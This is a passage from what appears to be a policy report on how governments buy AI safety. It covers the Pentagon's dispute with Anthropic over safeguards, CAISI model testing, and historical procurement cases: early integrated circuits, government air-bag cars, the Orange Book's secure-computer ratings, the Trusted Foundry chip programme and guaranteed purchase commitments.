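The risk of such a designation can matter more than the original contract. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a safeguard means losing a $100 million contract each year and running a 5 per cent yearly risk of a designation that would cost $3 billion in other sales. The average cost is $250 million a year, of which $150 million comes from the risk of designation. If courts confined designations to the department's own systems and the lost sales fell to $500 million, the average cost would be $125 million a year. The outcome of a rehearing could therefore affect other developers' decisions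 about their safeguards.

Companies that build products on someone else's model face some of this risk too. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant supply-chain terms may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report it and stop if the department tells them to. A company could reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready, but it would have to pay to test both. It could also choose a developer that accepts "all lawful uses", even if a different model had better safeguards.

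Competitors can take the business that a supplier gives up. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. They also describe a surge in public use of Claude. Several government bodies remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it in April. A developer with an unusually capable model and many private customers can refuse a government demand, but a small company with one product and one large public customer probably can't.

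MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials argued more broadly in a court filing that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. Their argument has force, but it doesn't follow that every safeguard is equally risky for a supplier. The department objected to limits on what its staff could do, and its October guidance still lets officials ask suppliers about safeguards and evaluations. A supplier of a tool that detects attacks on government models is much less likely to face such a dispute.

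How a supplier offers exceptions may also matter. A Defense Department official said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He later cited this as the basis for his claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. The California judge found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. A supplier could avoid some of this trouble by writing any exceptions into the contract before work starts.

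### Pressure for more testing

In May 2026, the same administration moved towards testing the most advanced models before release, as CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. A day before the announcement, there were reports that officials were considering a system for clearing new models before release. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. Officials may find a danger they can see for themselves more persuasive than an estimate of average losses.

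During the year, a former Anthropic employee was reportedly forced out as CAISI's director after four days and replaced. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House. Closer ties to the president may help an evaluator get its findings acted on, but they make it harder to publish findings that embarrass him.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed requiring safety reviews of federal AI suppliers, which would go further than the voluntary testing agreements and the White House Accord. Such a review would be a minimum requirement for every bidder, with the same strengths and limits as any other minimum requirement.

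If Congress let the president decide what the review covers, a later administration could replace a test of whether models help with weapons with a test of political balance. Writing the main tests into law would make them last longer, but Congress might be slow to update them as models change. CAISI's budget could also limit the number of reviews. If each model needed a new test costing $700,000, as in the earlier example, the whole $10 million budget would cover about 14 models.

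A government can quickly cut the staff who judge what it buys, as happened at the Pentagon's operational test office. Congress created the office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save about $300 million a year.

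The office may well have duplicated some work, since the armed services have their own testers and CDAO also tests AI. But the services' testers belong to the organisations that want the new equipment, while this office reports to the defence secretary and Congress. A smaller independent office has fewer people to question whether a supplier's tests resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the product.

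The announcement of the cuts included the $300 million saving, but any harm to safety would be hard to detect this soon. A fault that testers never looked for may stay hidden until the system fails in the field. There is no public evidence so far that the cuts have let a dangerous AI system into use.

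## Purchases that helped start a market: microchips and air bags

A safety premium is easier to defend if paying it now reduces it later. US public buyers were early customers for two products that later became common. In 1962 they bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold, and the average price fell by 95 per cent over the next six years. In the 1980s they bought a few thousand cars with air bags. Air bags are now standard, though probably more because of a federal rule than because of those orders.

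### How early orders lower later prices

A large early order lets the maker spread the cost of design and equipment over more units. It also gives the maker practice, which matters because chips go through many production steps and a fault at any of them can ruin the chip. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the US chip industry, reports that typically 9 per cent of a new product's chips survive every stage, compared with 26 per cent for a mature one. The mature process therefore gets almost three times as many working chips from the same silicon. Early customers also build up a record of how the product behaves in use, which can reassure later buyers even if the price hasn't changed.

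The learning curve describes what practice does to cost. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of the next unit falls by roughly the same percentage. If c₀ is the cost when makers have produced x₀ units, and r is the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling, the cost after x units is

c = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(log₂ r)

*Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) cites an estimate that the cost of early chips fell by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

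A device might cost $100 when makers have produced 1,000 of them, with the cost falling by 25 per cent each time total production doubles. It would then cost $75 after 2,000 units, $56 after 4,000 and $42 after 8,000. If private customers will pay no more than $45, they won't buy until makers have produced nearly 7,000. A government that buys 7,000 units at cost, after the first 1,000, pays about $91,000 more than it would have paid at $45 each, and private customers can then start buying.

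The same order has much less effect later on. An order for 1,000 units doubles cumulative output when makers have produced 1,000, but raises it by only 0.1 per cent when they have produced a million.

### Chips for missiles and spacecraft

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other parts on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first in 1958 without government money, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

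| Year | Average price | Total US sales | Sales to the US government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
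| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The sales figures are in Slomovic's history, and the prices come from the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years.

Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between 11 and 12 times over those years, and the average price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling, within the range Mowery cites. But prices can fall for reasons other than lower costs. Electronics (1964), a trade magazine, reported that Fairchild, the other leading chip maker, had cut some prices from $25 to $5, and asked whether a price war had begun. Fairchild may have made such steep cuts as much to win customers as because its costs had fallen.

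The government spent about $111 million on chips in the first four years, and helping the industry was not its main reason. Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* explains that early chips cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, but saved size, weight and power, which mattered greatly in missiles and spacecraft. In a demonstration computer for the Air Force, 587 chips replaced 8,500 transistors and other parts. The Apollo programme used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total.

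Reliability was the other reason. A 1952 study found that 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment wasn't working properly because of faulty vacuum tubes, which transistors later replaced. Transistors were more reliable, but a large system had thousands of them, and many failures happened at the connections between parts. An integrated circuit has fewer of these connections. In the break-even formula, L was the loss of a missile or a crew, so even a small improvement in reliability could justify an expensive chip.

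The orders helped suppliers in other ways too. The government paid in instalments as work progressed, which gave young firms cash, and military engineers reported faults in detail. Officials wanted a second supplier for important parts, so firms shared designs and know-how with competitors. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that met military needs.

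The armed forces were less successful at choosing which technology to develop than at specifying what they needed and buying it from whoever could supply it. The Army spent $26 million on one way of shrinking electronics, and the Navy and Air Force paid for others, but none of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. New firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors in 1959 but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales.

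Public orders for integrated circuits came before commercial ones. *The Integrated Circuit*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that the government still bought 85 per cent of the circuits produced in 1964, when Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer to use them, and that IBM shipped its first in 1969. Private firms would probably have adopted the circuits eventually without those orders, since Texas Instruments saw commercial uses from the beginning, but nobody can say how many years later.

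### How the military lost its influence

Government purchases of integrated circuits kept growing through the 1960s, but private purchases grew much faster. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10 per cent, and chip makers had less reason to meet military requirements. The armed forces wanted chips that could survive heat and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same design for the life of a weapon. Commercial customers replaced their products far sooner and ordered more predictably.

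In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use, and chose the first contractors in 1980. Slomovic reports that the programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The contractors delivered working chips, but by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was getting circuit cards that used them. The contractors said that managers of weapons programmes didn't want to risk untried technology. The chips also still cost more than older ones. By contrast, in the 1960s the department had been eager to buy chips that it hadn't paid to invent.

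### The government's air-bag cars

General Motors sold some cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, but too few to show how well the bags worked. In 1979, GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* found that data from real roads were still too limited to estimate reliably how many deaths and serious injuries air bags would prevent. Drivers had little reason to pay for air bags without this evidence, and carmakers couldn't collect it unless people bought cars that had them.

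GSA could be such a customer because it ran a fleet of 84,000 vehicles. When it had tried to buy safer cars before, the law capped the wholesale price of a sedan at $1,500, and the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that few companies bid. In 1982 GSA's new head, Gerald Carmen, began asking carmakers for better safety equipment. Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate who had long campaigned for air bags, claims that he persuaded Carmen to buy some. Nader writes in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* that General Motors opposed the specification but Ford was willing to meet it. Only Ford bid, and GSA ordered 5,000 Tempo sedans from the 1985 model year with driver air bags.

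GSA paid for the cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, paid for the air bags, which cost an estimated $1,050 per car, or about $5.25 million in all. This raised a question under the purpose rule, because NHTSA was using research money to equip another agency's cars. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), requested by Congress, reviewed the purchase and a related project to fit air bags to police cars. It found that NHTSA could run both as research and development and could encourage other fleet owners to order air bags. It also found no sign that NHTSA's promotion would give Ford an undue advantage over its competitors.

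The fleets could show whether carmakers could produce air bags, whether the bags stayed reliable in daily use, and whether drivers would accept them. GAO didn't expect the research to prove that air bags saved lives, because the fleets were too small to produce statistically significant data on deaths and injuries. When Ford delivered the cars in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole hoped that the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer air bags to everyone and private companies to order them for their own fleets (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

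GSA and Ford couldn't agree on a price for 1986 cars. In April 1987 GSA announced a $12 million contract for 1,500 more cars with air bags, which brought its total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. The contract works out to $8,000 per car including the air bag, so it doesn't show whether air bags had become cheaper. The Defense Department bought another 300 of the 1985 cars, and NHTSA paid to fit air bags in 539 police cars.

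### What happened in the crashes

By the end of March 1989 the air bags had inflated in 167 crashes. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reports that 148 of the drivers had minor injuries or none, and 14 had moderate or serious injuries. No driver is known to have been hurt more badly. NHTSA knew of no case in which a bag had failed to inflate when it should have. By the rule of three, 167 successes and no failures imply a true failure rate below about 1.8 per cent.

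NHTSA had an interest in a good result, and the result depended partly on how it judged one crash. A Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, and the crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the bag could inflate. The driver died. NHTSA didn't count this as a failure because it concluded that no air bag could have saved the driver, which seems reasonable at that speed.

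Two air bags also went off in parked, empty cars. One was a police car whose warning light had shown an electrical fault that nobody acted on. The suppliers changed both designs. Finding such faults in about 7,300 cars was much cheaper than finding them in millions.

The federal fleets couldn't reveal the danger air bags posed to children, because their cars had bags only on the driver's side and government employees don't usually drive their children around in government cars. After air bags became common, passenger bags killed children sitting in the front seat. Automotive Fleet later reported that air bags had saved about 15,000 lives and were blamed for 242 deaths, many of them children or small women. In 1997, the worst year, 31 of the 53 people killed were children.

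### Did the orders create the air-bag market?

Nader credits GSA with starting the competition that led Chrysler to make driver air bags standard on six models in 1988. The order of events fits his account. After Ford delivered the government's cars, Driver's *Saving Face* (1986) reported that Ford was offering driver air bags as an option on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz. Insurance companies also bought some of the cars, and Nader reports that Travelers alone ordered 600.

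But Ford had done some of the work before Carmen asked for bids. Several key parts of the Tempo's air bag came from an experimental programme of 1981, according to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. By Nader's own figure, nearly 300,000 cars on American roads had air bags in early 1988, most of them made by Mercedes, which had no part in the order. The federal Tempos were about 2 per cent of that total. Nader credited competition from both Mercedes and Ford with changing General Motors' mind about air bags.

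A stronger rival explanation is the rule on automatic crash protection that Dole issued in 1984. It required carmakers to fit devices that protected people without their having to do anything. The requirement started with 10 per cent of 1987 cars, according to Nader in *Air Bag Decision*, and reached all new cars by the 1990 model year. Dole would have withdrawn it if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat-belt laws, but not enough did. Carmakers had reason to expect a rule even before 1984, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the Reagan administration had broken the law by revoking an earlier one.

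The rule didn't require air bags, since carmakers could use seat belts that closed automatically. Chrysler used both, with an air bag for the driver and an automatic belt for the passenger, according to Automotive Fleet. The rule therefore explains why every carmaker needed something new by 1990, but not why so many chose air bags. The government's crash record, competition from Mercedes and discounts from insurers may all have influenced that choice, but no study separates their effects.

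Judging by the learning curve, the orders were probably too small to make air bags cheap. Nader estimated that mass production would bring the cost below $300 for the whole front seat. If the 5,000th bag cost $1,050 and costs fell by 25 per cent per doubling, as with early chips, Ford would have had to make about 100,000 bags to reach $300. The extra 1,800 federal cars would have lowered the cost only to about $920. The rule could provide enough volume because it eventually applied to millions of cars a year. The purchases gave carmakers and regulators experience with air bags, which the rule then helped to spread.

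### The government's share of AI sales

The US government is a far smaller customer for AI than it was for early chips. On 16 June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI, running until July 2026 and worth up to $200 million. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year. The full $200 million would have been 2 per cent of that, but the department obligated just under $2 million when it signed, or 0.02 per cent.

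| Defense Department agreement with OpenAI | Amount | Share of revenue in June 2025 ($10 billion a year) | Share of revenue in September 2026 (about $70 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200 million | 2% | 0.3% |
| Obligated at signing | $2 million | 0.02% | 0.003% |

The $70 billion figure is less certain than the others because Axios attributed it to unnamed sources. The department may have obligated more after signing, and OpenAI has other public customers. Even so, the government would need to buy hundreds of times as much to have the influence over OpenAI that it had over chip makers in 1962.

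Wider totals support the same conclusion. US agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, an average of about $1.9 billion a year. That figure counts commitments rather than payments, and it includes money for consultants and firms that build systems on other companies' models.

Revenue can understate how much the government uses a product. An agency with thousands of staff on a $1 deal adds almost nothing to a developer's sales, but it may give the developer useful feedback and a well-known customer to cite. These benefits could make the developer more willing to accept the agency's terms, though the agency has little financial leverage because it pays so little.

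### What a small buyer can still change

Air bags show that a buyer with a tiny share of the market can get a new product if one supplier has a design ready and somebody pays the whole extra cost. GSA's 5,000 cars were a minor order for Ford. An agency could similarly ask an AI developer for a feature the developer has built but doesn't sell, such as detailed logs of what an AI agent did. The agency would be much less likely to change how a developer trains its main model, because private customers pay for nearly all of that work and may not want the change.

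Public orders can matter more to the small firms that sell safety tools and evaluations. If a monitoring company has installed its product for ten customers, orders from ten agencies double its number of installations. In the earlier example, the monitor for the benefits chatbot cost $900,000 to set up. If that cost fell by 20 per cent each time the number of installations doubled, it would be $720,000 after the second ten installations and $576,000 after the next twenty. Nobody has established a learning rate for this work, so 20 per cent is only an illustration.

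The comparison with chips has limits because software costs almost nothing to copy. A second customer makes a monitor cheaper mainly by sharing the cost of writing it, even if the supplier has learned nothing. Learning matters more for work that people must repeat, such as fitting the monitor to each agency's systems or checking a new version. Some of what suppliers learn also goes out of date. A chip maker that reduced waste on one design could apply much of what it learned to the next, but an evaluator may have to discard a set of questions once new models answer nearly all of them correctly.

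An agency that wants to build a market could copy the armed forces' practice of using a second supplier. It could pay one evaluator to design a test and another to learn to run it. That would cost more at first, but the agency would no longer depend on one firm, and the second evaluator might find mistakes in the first one's method.

GSA and NHTSA's way of splitting the cost would also suit AI. The benefits office could pay for an ordinary chatbot and CAISI could pay for the monitor, provided that CAISI's appropriation covered the work and the trial produced useful research. The office then wouldn't have to justify spending benefits money on a market for safety tools. A trial in 20 offices at $100,000 each would cost CAISI $2 million, a fifth of its $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026. The trial might also show whether such monitors are reliable and whether staff read the warnings, which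 regulators would need to know before requiring monitors everywhere.

Such a trial is most likely to start a lasting market when private customers have the same problem as the government. Banks and hospitals also need to detect attacks on their chatbots, so they might buy a monitor once agencies have shown that it works. They have little reason to buy a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If such tests became cheaper, governments could afford more of them, but most orders would still have to come from governments or from developers that must run the tests by law.

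## Purchases that stayed in a small government market: secure computers and trusted chips

Private customers eventually wanted integrated circuits and air bags as much as the government did. The US government spent decades trying to buy secure computers and, later, securely made chips, but few private customers sought them.

### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, many people began using one computer at once, from separate terminals. The armed forces wanted these computers to keep secrets from users without clearance, a capability called multilevel security, which LOCK later offered. In 1972 an Air Force panel reported that no existing computer could do this safely, and that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997).

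The Air Force helped pay for a secure version of Multics, an operating system that Honeywell sold, but the funding collapsed in 1976. Lipner explains in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving.

The Defense Department then decided to publish security criteria and test ordinary commercial products against them, instead of paying for special computers. In 1981 it set up a centre for this inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications. The centre tested products for free and listed those that passed, so procurement officers could name a grade in their requests for bids. In August 1983 it published the criteria, which became known as the Orange Book because of the colour of their cover.

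| Class | What it added | Evaluations to 1990 | Evaluations 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Logins and basic protection of files | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | A record of what each user did | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, with rules that users can't override | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | Those rules applied throughout the system, and a search for hidden leaks | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | A small security core, with evidence that other software can't bypass it | 0 | 5 |
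| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security rules | 1 | 3 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of some products. The centre expected suppliers to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that multilevel security needed. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed customers would want the stronger controls and suppliers would hurry to provide them.

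By 1990 only two general-purpose systems, Multics at B2 and Honeywell's SCOMP at A1, had reached B2 or above. The other B2 evaluation was of a secure local network. The four B1 evaluations covered three products. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, found that hardly any products changed their level of assurance between 1984 and 2006.

Much of this history comes from people who took part. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later cancelled a secure computer at Digital Equipment, a large computer maker. Smith worked on LOCK. Marvin Schaefer, who wrote *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, was the centre's chief scientist. MacKenzie and Pottinger were outside historians who interviewed many participants and received some funding from the US Navy and Army.

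### A rating without orders

Suppliers could advertise a place on the centre's list, but the listing didn't oblige any agency to buy their products. One person told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security in a request for bids and then waive or weaken the requirement. Officials had a reason to do this, because secure products were usually more expensive and less up to date than ordinary ones.

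Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even on them. If SCOMP had cost as much to develop as LOCK, about $23 million, 30 buyers would have had to pay roughly $770,000 each to cover development alone. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 per cent over a B3 rating. The company aimed for B3 and dropped the extra formal work needed for A1.

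Award rules could also stop an agency from requiring a security rating it was willing to pay for. After Multics got its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to require B2 or equivalent in a purchase. Schaefer recalls that a procurement officer refused because only one product could comply in time, which the officer considered anticompetitive. Other customers asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, a class the centre had dropped from its drafts because nobody could build a system that met it.

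The government didn't always pay for ratings, even on its own projects. Smith and his colleagues expected the NSA to fund the full A1 evaluation of LOCK's mail guard, an NSA project, but the agency wasn't prepared to do so and used the guard without it.

### Slow tests and changing requirements

The centre did not charge for evaluations, but suppliers had to keep a development team together while they waited for the result. The delays began with the Orange Book's wording. Evaluators had to decide what terms such as "named object" meant for each product, and the people who wrote the book often disagreed when asked.

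The centre treated each decision as a precedent. A ruling could take weeks, months or years, according to Schaefer, and it tended to add requirements to the ones already published. People called this "criteria creep". In Lipner's example, the Orange Book asked for few design documents at C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted on more because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Suppliers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide their own engineers.

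Even people who followed the drafts closely could misjudge a rating. The first public draft named RACF, an IBM security product for mainframes, as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. Lipner recalls that RACF didn't make sure new files were free of data from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought this would slow the computer too much. Schaefer remembers a different reason, that customers could turn off its record of user activity. The centre removed the named examples before it published the final version, so later evaluators had only the text.

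The centre made matters worse by hiring young graduates as evaluators. Suppliers complained that these evaluators knew less than the engineers whose work they judged. Evaluators also rarely suggested solutions, partly because a government employee's advice might count legally as an instruction to a contractor. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a defence network, got its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

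A supplier that completed this process had a rating for an old version of its product. The centre later created a scheme for checking updates without repeating the whole evaluation, but during Schaefer's time there it couldn't agree on how to apply the scheme at B2 and above.

### Security that got in the way

Multilevel security is hard to use because the computer has to prevent leaks without understanding what people write. Suppose an officer opens a secret report and then writes a message to someone without clearance. The computer can't determine whether the message repeats anything from the report, so it has to either block the message or rely on the officer not to leak anything.

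The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military message system based on such rules and found it almost unusable. Designers could exempt some programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee that the customer was paying for. On an earlier system at the Pentagon, users sometimes couldn't reopen files they had just created and closed. Schaefer couldn't persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on the centre's list.

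### Digital's cancelled computer

Digital Equipment conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but didn't begin full trials with outside users until late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, a common way to link office computers, and potential users complained.

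The system was also large for one its makers hoped to verify, with almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, longer than all of seL4, the small verified kernel described earlier.

Digital cancelled the system in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided too few people would buy it and updating it would cost more than sales would ever bring in. Export controls would also have interfered with sales, even to close NATO allies. Paul Karger and others who built the system were confident it could earn an A1 rating, and some thought it had enough potential customers. Lipner had a reason to defend his own decision, but Honeywell's sales and market estimate support his view.

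Most private companies didn't need what the higher classes offered, so they didn't make up for weak government demand. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. They had no system of clearances and secrecy levels for the software to enforce, and features like those of C2 met most of their needs. With so few buyers to share the fixed costs, each secure computer was expensive, which put off still more buyers. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* likewise attributes the lack of multilevel security in commercial products to its high cost and few users.

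### Was "C2 by '92" a success?

In the late 1980s the centre aimed for a lower security grade, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems graded C2 or higher, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most suppliers could reach C2 with their standard operating systems, and soon almost every commercial operating system available to government customers had gone through a C2 evaluation.

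There were 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight. The busiest year was 1994, with 17, two years after the deadline. Of the 56, 44 were at C2 or B1. The number at B1 grew the most, although repeat evaluations exaggerate the increase. B1 required stronger access rules than C2, but both levels required little evidence that the software enforced its rules correctly. NCSC's *A Guide to Procurement of Trusted Systems*, which sets out wording for contracts, is dated June 1993, too late for officials trying to meet the deadline.

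The policy can reasonably be called a success if its aim was to put basic protections into ordinary products. Access controls and the other features that C2 required are now common, and agencies didn't have to pay for a special government version to get them. Lipner questions how much credit the government deserves, because suppliers might have added the features anyway. Counting evaluations can't resolve this, because the count doesn't show what suppliers would have sold without the policy.

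The policy did much less to make computers resist attack. In the late 1990s, people who looked for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. A rating could also apply only under conditions that few customers would accept. In 1996, for example, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

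The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 1999. It lets a buyer choose security features separately from the strength of the evidence. Critics in Europe had argued that the Orange Book's fixed classes excluded simple products with very strong evidence. Schaefer preferred the fixed classes because a procurement officer could use them without being a computer expert.

The newer scheme attracted far more suppliers, with 200 to 300 evaluations a year by 2013, but few were at the higher levels of assurance. A middle-level evaluation cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months, according to 2006 GAO figures that Smith cites. Smith estimated that only 3 to 6 per cent of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security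 enough to justify their cost, and limited them to narrow tests of particular features.

### The Pentagon's trusted chips

A military chip may need protection during manufacture, because someone at the factory could copy the design or tamper with it. A factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs is called a foundry. In 2004 the Defense Department started its Trusted Foundry programme to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers. Under an annual contract, IBM gave the whole US government access to advanced chips from a secure American plant.

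The department had lost the buying power it had in the 1960s, when the government bought most of the country's integrated circuits. GAO found that the department needed small numbers of unusual chips, including some that no commercial customer wanted, and that its requirements had "very little influence" on the market.

The programme also depended on one supplier, IBM, whose plant was the department's only American source of the most advanced chips, according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. In 2015 IBM sold its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company, with the approval of the government committee that reviews foreign takeovers. The statement warned that the department had lost its guaranteed source and faced "potentially alarming vulnerabilities".

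GlobalFoundries kept making the department's chips, but the arrangement fell behind the leading technology. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that it covered only chips of the 32-nanometre generation or older. Newer generations have smaller numbers and generally fit more circuits into the same space. Military customers later had secure American capacity down to 14 nanometres, but GlobalFoundries then put its 7-nanometre work on hold. An industry and government working group, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*, had already warned of a possible "crisis" for the department. The Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, judged that the department's position was more precarious than it had been just after the IBM sale.

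The department began looking for ways to use factories it didn't control. One was split fabrication, in which one plant makes the first layers of a chip and another finishes it, so that the first plant never has the complete design. In 2017 the department hoped to gain access to several leading-edge plants by 2019. The Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes the new policy as "quantifiable assurance". Under this policy, the buyer relies on evidence about the chip and how it was made rather than on the factory's trusted status. The inspector general restricted the full report, so the public can't judge how well the change is going.

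The older arrangement has continued alongside the new policy. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports that GlobalFoundries announced a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, the third of its kind in a row. That would average $310 million a year, but the initial funding was only $17.3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the total, according to *GlobalFoundries Lands $3.1B U.S. Defense Contract to Secure Domestic Chip Supply*, a post by the parts distributor IBS Electronics. The $3.1 billion is therefore better read as a spending limit than as a promise. The contract also pays for the chips themselves, so its value doesn't show how much extra the department pays for security.

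Trusted Foundry has lasted more than 20 years because the department kept paying, but it has not created a large private market. That may be good enough for a buyer that only wants its own supply. The buyer is still vulnerable when a supplier sells a plant or stops investing in new technology, and its small orders give it little say in either decision.

### Which conditions also hold for AI

Agencies that buy assured AI systems today face several of the same problems. They are a small part of the market for leading models, and products change faster than they did in the 1980s. Digital took about eight years to go from first plans to full outside trials, while a leading AI model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks. An evaluator that needs months to interpret one requirement would never finish evaluating a model while it was still current.

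Agencies could avoid some of the centre's mistakes. They could publish a worked example for each requirement, showing evidence that would pass and evidence that would fail, and set a deadline for rulings on disputed wording. They could also ask for a specific safety claim and accept any sound evidence for it, rather than naming a grade that only one product has. That would make it harder for a procurement officer to reject the requirement as anticompetitive.

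Private demand may be stronger for some AI safety products than it was for secure computers. Banks had little use for software that enforced military secrecy levels, but they share the government's need to detect attacks on chatbots. Few private customers want tests of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons, so demand for those tests is closer to demand for computers in the Orange Book's higher classes.

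A supplier can also produce some evidence that remains useful after the model is replaced. Digital's secure system depended on one line of computers, and LOCK's software was hard to move to newer hardware. By contrast, a small program that controls which files a chatbot can open may also work with the next model. The supplier would have to recheck the connection between the program and the model but could reuse much of the evidence about the program.

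An agency can limit its dependence on one supplier more easily with software than with chips. It can't keep a spare chip plant, but it can require a monitoring company to deposit its code and test records with a third party, which would release them if the company closed or a new owner ended the service. Another firm could then take over, though it would need time to learn the code. A leading AI developer is much less likely to agree to deposit its main model, so an agency that relies on one developer still needs a tested alternative.

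The highest grade would be harder to define for AI than it was for secure computers. A1, the top grade for secure computers, could include a written rule that secret data must not reach an uncleared user, whereas a language model has no full specification of good behaviour. A government could still set a compulsory minimum for the parts that suppliers can assure now, such as access controls and activity logs. If it wants more than the minimum, it should expect to place orders for it, because most computer suppliers that reached C2, a lower grade, saw no reason to go further.

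## Guaranteed purchases: biodefence, vaccines and AI

Makers of secure computers could earn a government rating without getting any orders. A government can go further and promise, before a product exists, to buy it once it works. This costs the government little at first, but suppliers will spend their own money on the product only if they expect the government to keep its promise.

### When a promise makes a supplier invest

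Suppose a supplier must spend K on development and has a chance p of ending up with a product that meets the buyer's specification. If it succeeds and the buyer keeps its promise, the supplier earns a margin of M, which is the price of the promised orders minus the cost of making them. If c is the chance that the buyer keeps the promise, the supplier invests if

c·p·M ≥ K

Suppose a supplier has a 40 per cent chance of developing a successful product, the promised margin is £50 million and development costs £15 million. If the supplier fully trusts the buyer to pay, it expects £20 million before development costs and goes ahead. If it sees only a 60 per cent chance of being paid for a successful product, it expects £12 million and doesn't go ahead. It would need to put that chance at 75 per cent or more.

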